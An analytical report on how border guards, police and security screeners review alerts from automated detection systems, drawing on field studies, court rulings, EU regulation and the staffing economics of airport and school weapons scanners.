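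Some guards distrusted the gates for this reason. One called the machine stupid and said managers could turn down its vigilance with a click of a mouse. "They can't turn down mine," he added. He was right that a threshold is easy to change, but a long queue may well make a guard less vigilant too.

Authorities can also apply a risk flag to a whole flight. Frontex and the Danish authorities regarded certain routes from Italy, Greece and Spain as "high-risk", meaning that people without papers were likely to use them. Police spot-checked arrivals on these routes, and each officer chose whom to stop. One officer, Hans, told a new colleague that they didn't stop "Mr. and Mrs. Hansen", and said he could recognise undocumented Afghan men by shoes that were too fancy for the rest of their clothes. On a flight from Italy, the two officers stopped three of the four passengers of African origin and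 found that all three had valid documents. The fourth walked past while the officers were busy.

Several officers told Møhl that these checks amounted to racial profiling. The flag concerned a route, but the officers had to choose which person to check, and they had little besides appearance to go on. Management also expected a certain number of checks each week. Because the checks covered mainly people who looked foreign, the resulting figures did too, and they could then justify more checks of the same kind.

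### Officers who trust their own eyes

Finnish border guards describe their work in similar terms. For *'When something doesn't fit the story'*, Fabritius (2024) interviewed guards and observed training at the Border and Coast Guard Academy, focusing on the decision to let a traveller pass or refer her for further inspection. The guards said that technology had not weakened their discretion. They said suspicion begins when a traveller's story doesn't fit or doesn't feel right. They judge what Fabritius calls the "story-human", which combines the person's body, account, documents and surroundings, and data systems supply only pieces of this.

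The guards may be right that a person can connect details that no single database combines. But they also base their sense of professional worth on this ability, which gives them a reason to defend it, and their own accounts don't measure how accurate their judgement is. To measure that, the border service would have to fully inspect a random sample of travellers and compare the results with those for people the guards had picked.

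The Dutch border police were similarly confident when they got an automated system for selecting vehicles. *Objectivity and accountability in migration control using risk assessment tools* (Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish, 2018) examines this system, Amigo-boras, a set of smart cameras on 15 motorways near the German and Belgian borders. Police there may stop only some of the traffic, for at most six hours a day on each road. The government promised that the cameras would make selecting vehicles faster and more objective.

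In the Amigo-boras system, a camera photographs the front of each vehicle, and software compares it with risk profiles. An officer at a computer checks any match and passes it to colleagues by the road, who decide whether to stop the vehicle. The researchers spent about 800 hours on 57 patrols and filled in a form for each of 330 stops. Only ten stops came from a match. The system wasn't running on every patrol, but matches were rare even when it was.

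Officers usually decided for themselves which vehicles to stop. They also let flagged vehicles go, because the system picked out families on holiday and elderly couples. When they stopped a flagged vehicle, they often said they would have chosen it anyway. One officer called the system redundant for that reason.

Officers ignored the alerts partly out of pride, but also because the alerts contained very little information. Official documents had described advanced profiling, but the cameras could read only the number plate. The profiles also covered age, sex and the number of people in the car, which officers had to check themselves. Profiles for human trafficking by Bulgarians, Romanians and Hungarians were among the most used, so a hit might mean little more than that a Hungarian car had crossed the border. Such a profile built suspicion of a nationality into the software, so officers who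 ignored its hits weren't rejecting an objective assessment.

Nobody can check whether the officers chose better, either. Amigo-boras recorded which vehicles it flagged but not whether police stopped them, and a separate database held the results of the stops. Staff would have had to match the two by hand, which the force had not done. Dekkers and colleagues point out that an officer could blame the system for an unjustified stop, since nobody could easily establish whether the officer or the system had selected the vehicle.

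For comparison, the study examines a tool whose users do leave records. US immigration officers used it for recommendations on whether to detain someone. It made a recommendation in 461 of 585 cases from the Baltimore area in 2013, and officers departed from it in 101 of those (22%). It left the other 124 cases (21% of the total) to a supervisor. The study reports that 43% of decisions did not follow a recommendation, but it got that figure by adding the 22% and the 21%, which are shares of different totals. The correct figure is 38%, or 225 of the 585 cases.

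Dekkers and colleagues conclude that the tool had limited influence, but the records show that officers followed 90% of its recommendations to detain someone without bond. This doesn't prove that they deferred to the tool, since they might have detained most of those people without its advice. The tool recommended release only five times, and officers detained four of those people anyway, so their discretion did not consistently favour the people they assessed.

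### Europe's unfinished systems

Europe is having considerable trouble introducing new automated border checks. The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for most short-stay visitors from outside the EU and records their faces and fingerprints. In July 2026 the EU acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" but refused to suspend the system (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). Rules that had allowed some flexibility expired in September. Corry (2026, *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*) reported queues of 150 minutes in Prague on the first day of full enforcement. He also reported that processing a passenger now took 90 seconds instead of 20, which would cut a booth's capacity from 180 people an hour to 40.

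Authorities sometimes respond by switching the system off. They reported having to do so when it was overwhelmed, which left passengers' biometrics uncollected (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*). Sandra's overrides let through one passenger at a time, after she had looked at each of them, whereas switching off the EES removes the biometric check for everyone in the queue, including anyone it would have flagged.

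The travel industry kept up its pressure on the EU in September (Euronews, *EU under industry pressure over ‘shambolic’ EES rollout*, 2026). It was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in early December (Cudahy, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*, 2026).

The delays have spread to the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a €20 permit for visitors who don't need a visa. It would let authorities identify suspects when they apply, before they reach an airport. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it without setting a new date, and Corry's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026) attributed the delay to technical failures in the EES. By mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely. According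 to the German government, the central EU router that is meant to pass airlines' data to national authorities was also still under development in June 2026.

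## Does human judgement correct the machine?

Officers can frequently overrule a detection system without improving the results. Agencies that use these systems often defend them by saying that a person makes the final decision, which assumes that people notice when the machine is wrong. The Metropolitan Police make this argument about face matches, and European law requires a person to make the final decision on passenger data.

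### What makes an override useful

Suppose a system issues 100 alerts, 50 right and 50 wrong. The table shows which alerts three hypothetical operators would uphold.

| Operator | Right alerts kept | Wrong alerts kept | Share of kept alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Dismisses 40% at random | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Dismisses 20% of right alerts and 60% of wrong ones | 40 | 20 | 67% |

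The random operator and the selective one both dismiss 40 alerts, so a manager who only counted overrides couldn't tell them apart. Only the selective operator makes the remaining alerts more reliable. In general, a review multiplies the odds that an alert is right by

(1 − a) / (1 − b)

where a is the share of right alerts that the officer dismisses and b is the share of wrong alerts that she dismisses. For the selective operator this is 0.8 / 0.4, so the odds double. If a and b are equal, the factor is 1, and the officer has reduced the number of alerts without improving them.

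A factor above 1 doesn't guarantee that the review is worthwhile. The selective operator loses 10 correct alerts to remove 30 wrong ones. That may be a good exchange for shoplifting alerts, but not for bomb alerts.

Officers also have to dismiss wrong alerts equally often for every group of travellers. If they dismiss 60% of wrong alerts about white travellers but only 30% of those about Black travellers, a wrong alert about a Black traveller is 1.75 times as likely to lead to a search, even if the machine makes mistakes equally often for both groups.

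Security agencies can seldom run this test on their own records, because nobody finds out whether a dismissed alert was correct. The best field evidence comes from a different kind of work, where a software fault happened to create the conditions the test needs.

### Call screeners who noticed the errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software used public records about the family to give staff a score from 1 to 20, reflecting how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

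Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Causing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards and compared the workers' decisions with both versions.

Workers investigated 66% of calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the mark. The study gives no separate figure for correct marks, but it was probably around 70%, since workers investigated 71% of all calls that deserved the mark, almost regardless of the score they saw. On these numbers, the workers pass the first part of the test, with a factor of about 1.2, but they still followed more than half of the wrong marks.

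The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and to 15% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, workers clearly corrected it only in the top range. A false alarm at a checkpoint is like a score that is too high, so the study's evidence is weaker on dismissing an alert than on acting without one.

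De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for unequal treatment. They found no sign that workers were less willing to follow correct mandatory marks for families in richer neighbourhoods, and only a slight difference between Black and white children. These findings apply only to correct marks, because the study doesn't report how often workers dismissed wrong ones for each group.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the software would have given with correct data. Even that score may have been a poor guide to the child's safety. The workers were well placed to notice such errors because they heard the call, could look up the correct records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers think these conditions mattered but could not test them separately.

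Security officers seldom have all of these advantages. A border analyst can look up other records, and a baggage screener can study the image. But an officer who sees a box on the hip of a generic figure has no independent information until she asks or searches.

### Newer experiments

Recent experiments on advice from artificial intelligence (AI) have had similar results, although none of those described here involved security officers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They clearly distinguished good advice from bad, switching in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but they also gave up a correct answer in 34% of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

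Human review may help least in the cases where it is most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions that a system passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the 76 questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Alerts just above a threshold also rest on weak evidence, and agencies rely on officers to decide which are real.

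Human review worked better in a study of court cases. Courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, and in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) people checked such cases against a set of legal requirements. Unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement, but people with its help generally did better than both the AI and the unassisted group, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. A reviewer can therefore correct a machine that is better at the task than she is, provided she notices things it misses. The set requirements probably helped because reviewers knew what to look for, whereas an operator judging whether a scene on a station camera matters has no such list.

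Overrides can also be rare for good reasons. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with help from AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the AI's responses. They got just over a third of the questions right alone and 81.7% with the AI systems, more than the roughly 75% they would have scored by always picking the best AI on the team for each question. People who followed the AI were usually right to do so. The same could be true of police operators who accept nearly every face match, if nearly every match is correct. But their acceptance rate wouldn't show what they do with the few that are wrong.

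### Pressure, stereotypes and borrowed authority

De-Arteaga and colleagues review research suggesting that people rely too much on an automated system when the task is complex or time is short. Checking a face match can involve both. The London operator who ran across Leicester Square after the wrong man noticed only later that the two pictures differed, though one incident can't show how much the hurry contributed to the mistake.

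The kind of task may matter too. Researchers have found that people defer too much to machines mainly in aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and other work where there is a fact to be checked, and that they ignore good advice mainly when the system predicts what someone will do. If security followed this pattern, officers would believe face matches and bag alarms too readily and risk flags too seldom. That fits the London operators, who accepted most matches in the early trials, and the Dutch border police, who mostly ignored their profiling cameras. It doesn't fit baggage screeners, who in one experiment dismissed about half the correct alarms on bare explosives. A long run of false alarms may outweigh any general tendency to trust a machine.

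Studies of American judges show how overrides can follow stereotypes. Courts in Kentucky gave judges a risk score for people awaiting trial. According to research by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the racial gap in detention then widened for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so Black defendants were less likely to benefit from a reassuring score.

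*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes similar results. In one set of cases, judges' departures from the recommendation were linked to longer sentences for Black people, while every other characteristic examined was linked to leniency. The review also reports that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misbehaviour before trial. An average over all judges would hide the difference between these groups. Security managers who know only the average override rate have the same problem, because a few skilled officers could be making up for others who rely on a poor cue.

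People can also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with those that were too low for violent offences. At a checkpoint the consequences of an error are different, and an officer who fears missing a weapon might go along with false alarms but question mistaken clearances.

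Alerts harm an officer's judgement most when they match a suspicion she already has. Some airport staff have deliberately set off alarms to get such a match, but it can also happen without dishonesty. Dutch border police said they would have stopped many of the flagged cars anyway. If a profile selects Hungarian number plates and the officer also distrusts Hungarian drivers, the match adds no evidence, because the profile and the officer both rely on nationality. It may still feel like confirmation, and it gives the officer an official reason for the stop.

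Face matching can similarly reinforce suspicion. Fussey and colleagues use the sociologist David Matza's term "bureaucratic suspicion" for the police habit of looking first at people already in their files. Watchlists consist largely of custody photographs, so who gets matched depends partly on earlier police decisions. Matza warned that this kind of suspicion makes people seem different from others regardless of the evidence.

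In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge flagged the campaigner Shaun Thompson because he resembled his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to the High Court's summary of *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). Officers held him although he showed them identity documents. Checking the pictures again might not have helped, since the resemblance was real. The officers needed different evidence, which they had in his documents.

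### Where the law limits discretion and where it requires it

Courts and legislators have mostly tried to restrict officers' choices before an alert and preserve them afterwards. For example, they want to limit whom police can put on a watchlist but let officers reject a match.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which the judges said could include anyone of interest to the police.

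A "human failsafe" had reassured the lower court, because two people, at least one a police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone approached the person. The Court of Appeal did not think this satisfied the force's equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider possible discrimination in advance. It added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence.

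The force had relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts. Of the alerts for men, 34% were correct, compared with 18% for women. Two people on the watchlist had such generic features that the software often matched them, and they accounted for a number of the false alerts for women. The officer saw no bias in the figures. The court found that the figures couldn't show whether the software was biased, because they left out everyone who had passed the camera without an alert. Operators also see only the alerts, so however carefully they review them, they can't discover that the software misses one group more often than another.

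The High Court reached a different result on the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024. In April 2026 it held that the policy limits discretion enough, because it allows the cameras only in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- in protective security operations, including major events
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present.

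The judges accepted that some discretion has to remain. They read the policy's reference to "operational experience" as meaning the force's pooled evidence rather than the instincts of individual officers. They also found that the policy sets up a clear chain of command and oversight, which they called "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. The claimants had challenged where, why and against whom the police could use the cameras, so the case did not test how well operators judge matches. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was set to be appealed.

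Fussey and colleagues object to the 2020 judgment on the ground that officers also use discretion when they confirm a match. That is a fair description of police work, but a rule that removed this discretion would force officers to act on every match, which the human check is meant to prevent. The law could instead require forces to measure how well officers use their discretion.

#### Passenger data

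The EU's directive on passenger name records requires staff to review every automated hit individually before passing it to the police or border authorities. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that because automated processing has a "fairly substantial" margin of error, national units must give their analysts clear and objective criteria for reviewing hits. Analysts must drop a hit if they find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory. The units must also keep records of the reviews.

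The court restricted the software partly to protect individual review. The criteria for flagging passengers must be set in advance and must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. The court did not allow self-learning systems that change their own criteria. It reasoned that if nobody could tell why a program had flagged a passenger, the individual review might become pointless and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result.

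Germany's practice fits the rule in one respect, because its analysts review every case and drop almost six in ten. But the published figures don't show how many of the dropped cases were false or whether analysts treated similar passengers alike. The interviews conducted at a European targeting centre before the ruling show why the court wanted objective criteria. One analyst based an individual review partly on the guess that an Afghan suspect wouldn't want to travel to northern Iraq.

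In its ruling, the court also told the authorities to prefer the analyst's result to the automated one where the two differ. This is sensible if analysts dismiss wrong hits more often than right ones. The court treated human review as a safeguard and left national authorities to ensure that it works.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act will apply similar ideas to a wider range of systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers many uses in policing and border control. Suppliers must enable the people in charge to understand a system's limits, to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and to disregard or reverse its output. The article requires that people be able to do these things, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often they must catch a wrong result.

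The Act adds a two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This would rule out London's practice in the early trials, when one operator's acceptance was enough, although the Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom. EU or national law can drop the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it could bind a private company more strictly than a police force.

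The requirement that the two people check "separately" may also be weak. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic logs of both checks could be enough, even though two quick clicks would produce such a log.

Most of this has yet to take effect. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and border control, which the European Commission says will begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A face-matching system that a police force installs in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before the oversight rules apply to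 it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Confirmation bias* (2025) compared ways of supporting people who knew that an AI was usually but not always correct, and concluded that helping them effectively is far from simple. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless describes the main remedies as known, including asking people to make their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, keeping the workload manageable and auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the AI. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

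**An independent first judgement** gives limited protection against a wrong AI suggestion. The people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in a third of cases had already given their own answer before they saw the AI's. They might have done even worse if they had seen the suggestion at once, but the figures include no comparison with people who did. The method also suits some systems better than others. A baggage screener can judge an image before the software draws a frame on it, but a face-match operator sees the two pictures together only because the software has raised an alert.

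In a blind second review, the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. The argument for this is strong, but there is little direct evidence. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of right matches and 30% of wrong ones, and both must accept a match before anyone acts.

| Review | Right matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 30% | 3 |
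| Two people, blind | 81% | 9% | 9 |
| Two people, where the second copies the first half the time | 86% | 20% | 4.4 |

Copying removes much of the benefit of a second reviewer, so a force that wants a useful second opinion should hide the first one. Even two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions would do worse than the table suggests if some wrong matches look right to everyone. Both might well have accepted the match between Thompson and his brother. The pair also rejects nearly twice as many correct matches as one reviewer does, which would be a serious drawback in a search for explosives.

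Some evidence supports having officers log their reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions. The call screeners dropped about a third of marked calls even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, so a little extra work doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a system. But if an officer has to explain only her dismissals, accepting an alert is easier, so it makes more sense to ask for a short reason in both cases. A supervisor can also check the logged reasons for guesses like the one about northern Iraq.

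**Feedback on outcomes** can change behaviour, though not always for the better. In London, operators rejected slightly more matches after they first judged one incorrect. Other research, reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that people who see an algorithm repeat a mistake rely on it less, which could make them ignore good advice. The problem is worse in security work because officers soon learn when an alarm they acted on was false, but usually don't learn when an alarm they dismissed was correct. They will come to think the machine is less reliable than it is. Managers could correct this by checking a sample of dismissed alerts and telling officers the results. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing people where a system has succeeded and failed as they work with it, rather than giving them one accuracy figure at the start.

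Hiding the score is easy, and the case for doing so is good in face matching. South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity score, but it still seemed to influence them, and hiding it would keep them from counting the same evidence twice. The case is weaker for risk flags, because an analyst has to know why a rule flagged a passenger before she can look for an innocent explanation. Even then, more information can mislead. In the experiment on explanations, written ones led people without AI experience to accept wrong suggestions 73% of the time.

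An agency has to keep measuring the effect of whichever remedy it chooses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A trial that ended after a few months would not have shown this.

Officers' judgement is also harder to test when the system makes few mistakes. The Metropolitan Police recorded 17 false face matches in more than nine months of 2026, so even complete logs would take years to show whether officers dismiss wrong matches equally often for Black and white people. A force could get an answer sooner by inserting matches it knows to be wrong, as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. It would have to tell operators that these matches were tests before they sent anyone to stop a passer-by.

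## What automation saves once alert handling is counted

Agencies often buy detection software to save officers' time, but second reviewers, logged reasons and planted test matches all take up their time. The saving depends on how many alerts the software raises and how long officers take to resolve each one. Suppliers advertise the work their products remove but rarely publish either figure for sites in daily use.

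### Claims about staff, queues and attention

In *APIDS*, a sales page for software that recognises weapons in X-ray images, Smiths Detection promises airports fewer images to view, a lower workload, faster queues and lower running costs. A representative of its competitor SeeTrue told Passenger Terminal Today that airports could have "higher throughput with less headcount", and later "a lot fewer officers".

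Evolv, a US company that sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, made bolder claims. Its *A safer world; a better student experience* advertised screening up to 1,000 students in 15 minutes, ten times as fast as metal detectors, with "far fewer systems and staff". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, Evolv also claimed to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

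Other claims are about officers' attention. Smiths Detection promises "impartial and consistent" results and fewer human errors. In a presentation that ICAO published, an airport operator says software that clears harmless bags lets screeners "focus on the more complex images". Federal Times (2023) expected a new type of X-ray scanner at Boston's Logan airport to spare officers some of the mental effort of re-screening bags.

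These claims are plausible for the tasks they describe, since a screener who sees fewer images has less to do at the screen. But a manager deciding how many people to employ needs to know the total staff time, including the time officers spend on alarms. When Smiths Detection announced its European certification in April 2026, it said officers would review "significantly" fewer images but did not say how many officers or hours this would save.

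### Officer time per bag

Total officer time depends on how long officers look at each bag, what share of bags they search, and how long each search takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers look at every bag for 10 seconds and send 5% to a search that takes 180 seconds. The searches add an average of 9 seconds per bag, bringing the average officer time to 19 seconds per bag.

The airport then installs software and shows officers only the bags that trigger an alarm. Officers study each of these bags for 20 seconds, because the objects are harder to identify, and search 30% of them. An alarm takes 20 + 0.3 × 180 = 74 seconds on average, and a bag without an alarm takes no officer time. The software therefore saves time only if fewer than 19/74 of the bags, or about 26%, trigger an alarm.

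| Bags with an alarm | Officer time per bag | Compared with 19 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 seconds | 81% less |
| 10% | 7.4 seconds | 61% less |
| 20% | 14.8 seconds | 22% less |
| 26% | 19.2 seconds | about the same |
| 40% | 29.6 seconds | 56% more |

The break-even point also depends on how long a search takes. If T is the search time in seconds, the break-even alarm rate is

(10 + 0.05T) / (20 + 0.3T)

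This gives a break-even alarm rate of 34% for a one-minute search, 23% for five minutes and 20% for ten. Longer searches make the software less attractive because officers using it search a larger share of the bags they view. But the break-even rate never falls below one in six, or about 17%. Below that rate, officers view and search fewer bags than before, so they save time however long a search takes.

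Many cabin-baggage scanners should meet this condition. Smiths Detection's *Checkpoint Security in an Era of Social Distancing* (2020) gives the false alarm rate of the best CT machines as "as low as 5%". At that rate, officers in the example would save four-fifths of their time. However, the 5% rate covers only explosives, and alarms for guns, knives and other banned items would add to the total.

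The example also assumes that officers and software together find as many threats as officers did alone. Lowering the threshold to catch more threats can eliminate the time saved. For the invented detector in the discussion of thresholds, raising detection from 90% to 99% increased the share of harmless bags that set off alarms from 5% to 27%. Officers would then spend about 20 seconds per bag, slightly more than they did without the software.

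Airports that search every flagged bag save less time. If officers skip the image and go straight to a 180-second search, the break-even alarm rate drops to about 11%, even if nobody looks at the other bags. The Swiss researchers who favour such searches also want screeners to keep inspecting bags without an alarm. At a 5% alarm rate, that would take about 27 seconds per bag if officers still spent 19 seconds on each of the others. The extra 8 seconds may be justified if the searches find explosives that screeners would otherwise dismiss, but the airport would need more staff.

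US officers screen about 4.9 million carry-on bags a day, according to Federal Times, so small differences in the alarm rate matter a great deal. At 74 seconds per alarm, each extra percentage point would add about 1,000 hours of work a day. The Department of Homeland Security cited security in declining to tell the outlet the false alarm rate, so outsiders can't work out how much automation actually saves.

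### Savings at airports

Automation has most clearly reduced labour in hold baggage screening. Baker (2023), in *Smiths Detection launches automatic object recognition software*, reports that airports have for years shown officers only the hold baggage images that trigger an alarm, which reduces the number of images they view and helps to speed up screening. This method suits hold baggage because the software mainly has to find explosives. Passengers can't reach these bags during the flight, so they may pack items such as knives in them.

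The study of 33,819 airport images gives a rough estimate for cabin baggage. If inspectors had seen only the images that the model flagged, they would have viewed 61% fewer. Judging by the decisions they had made, they would still have sent about 23% of all bags to search, compared with 27% before, and they would have caught less contraband. With the invented viewing and search times above, officer time would fall from about 59 seconds per bag to 50, a saving of only 15%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 61%, but the time saving is much smaller because officers in this example spend most of their time searching bags.

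Better software can also reduce searches of people. An official told a US congressional subcommittee that a new algorithm for TSA's body scanners had cut the false alarm rate by 50%, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. A cut of that size would halve the number of pat-downs caused by false alarms without changing how officers work. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport has said that it needs fewer physical searches since replacing all 53 of its body scanners. Dutch News' *Schiphol introduces three-second scanners ahead of holiday rush* (2024) reports that the new machines analyse a passenger in under three seconds.

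At three seconds per passenger, a scanner could screen 1,200 people an hour if they walked through without a gap. ACI World's industry guide *Passenger Screening* (2019), which draws on trials at Schiphol, Heathrow and other airports, gives much lower figures. First-generation scanners handled 120 to 240 passengers an hour, and newer ones could handle more than 350. Airports rarely reached a machine's full capacity because the flow also depended on how fast bags moved and how many officers were resolving alarms.

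The guide also describes savings from body scanners. A metal detector doesn't record where each passenger's alarm was, so officers have to remember it. Busy airports either add staff for this or stop the queue during each search. A body scanner shows the location on a screen, so passengers can wait in line and each search is shorter. Officers also bend and twist less, which the guide expects to reduce injuries and sick leave.

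Even so, ACI World expects airports to need more staff if they use body scanners as the main check, particularly if they want to maintain or increase the number of passengers screened per hour. It says unnecessary alarms, such as those from wrinkled clothes, remain "quite high" and are part of the difficulty. Airports can therefore need more officers even when searches are faster, because the scanners detect more than metal and give officers more alarms to resolve.

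Schiphol still had staffing problems two years after it installed the new scanners. In a union survey reported by NL Times (2026), 88% of security guards said there were too few staff to do the work safely. The airport was reorganising its checkpoints at the time, so the survey doesn't show that the scanners had failed to save labour. The guards also warned of a shortage of female guards. Only a female guard may frisk a female traveller, so a lane can have enough staff in total and still lack someone who can do the search.

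### Weapons scanners in US schools

Evolv's advertised speed is just over one student per second. At that rate, the number of staff needed depends almost entirely on the alerts. In November 2024 the FTC accused the company of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons, ignored harmless items and saved labour.

In one of the FTC's examples, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and the knife was later used in a stabbing at the school. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023 Evolv offered a setting meant to catch more knives, but said some would still get through, false alarms would increase and schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items. The FTC argued that this made the system more like a cheaper metal detector.

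The time each alert takes then matters a lot. In Evolv's *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide*, a college reports that its secondary checks now take 10 to 15 seconds. It calls this a 200% reduction, which is impossible, though the checks may have taken three times as long before. Suppose 1,000 students arrive in 15 minutes and half of them set off a false alarm. At 10 to 15 seconds per check, the school would need six to nine people to keep up. If only 4.3% of the students set off a false alarm, one person could keep up.

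The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed and labour costs, and required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and its interim chief executive said the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that only five of the 65 districts that could leave early asked to do so. Most may have been satisfied with the scanners or had no replacement ready.

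Automated scanners still need staff, as school budgets show. The Granite School District in Utah paid $280,000 to lease scanners for four years and another $250,000 a year for security staff to run them, so staff accounted for almost four-fifths of the combined cost. Students also had to send their laptops through on a conveyor. The district called staffing its "biggest pain point" but considered the scanners an effective deterrent and said that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it introduced them. In neighbouring Salt Lake City, the school board stopped paying for scanner staff, and the one high school that kept the machines ran them with existing employees.

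These costs don't show whether metal detectors would have needed more people, but few US schools had metal detectors to replace. Only 6.2% of high schools checked students with them daily in 2021–22, according to federal figures that Blad cites. A scanner that needs fewer staff than a metal detector still adds jobs at a school that previously had no screening.

A district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million to install scanners at five high schools. NBC Chicago reports that the scanners detected five knives and repeatedly raised alerts for laptops. That is about $500,000 per knife, but the figure doesn't account for any weapons students decided not to bring.

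### The New York subway pilot

New York police tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The scanners raised 118 false alerts in 2,749 scans (4.29%) and detected 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway*. Police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or tools that passengers may carry.

If those were all the alerts, about one in 11 was for a knife. That rate is far higher than the share of airport bomb alarms that are for real bombs, but some of the knives may have been pocket knives that gave officers no reason to act. The lack of guns is little evidence of how well the scanner detects them, because there may have been none among so few passengers.

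The pilot also can't show whether the scanners save labour, because police did not publish how many officers staffed each scanner, how long a check took or how many passengers refused one. At Evolv's advertised speed, one system could have completed all 2,749 scans in about 41 minutes. The pilot averaged 92 scans a day, or fewer than five per station if all 20 had operated daily, so the machine's speed is very unlikely to have limited the number of scans.

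### Scanners since the settlement

Evolv kept growing after the settlement. By August 2026 it had about 9,200 scanners in use and was screening nearly 5 million people a day, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). It supplied about 1,800 schools, compared with about 800 in the FTC's complaint. Lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed requiring weapons detection in public schools, and the Georgia bill had passed the state's House by March 2026.

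Evolv's marketing has become more careful. In a school brochure, Evolv (2026) still advertises up to 1,000 students in 15 minutes, now for a dual-lane system, but states in a footnote that it ran or commissioned the supporting tests in controlled environments. In a sales document, Evolv (2026) puts more emphasis on staff, writing that "Technology alone doesn't stop threats – people do."

Schools have found ways to reduce unexplained alerts. In Charlotte, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the scanner, so that staff can see what probably triggered it. This avoids some searches by having students do part of the work. The scanners also find guns. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in a backpack.

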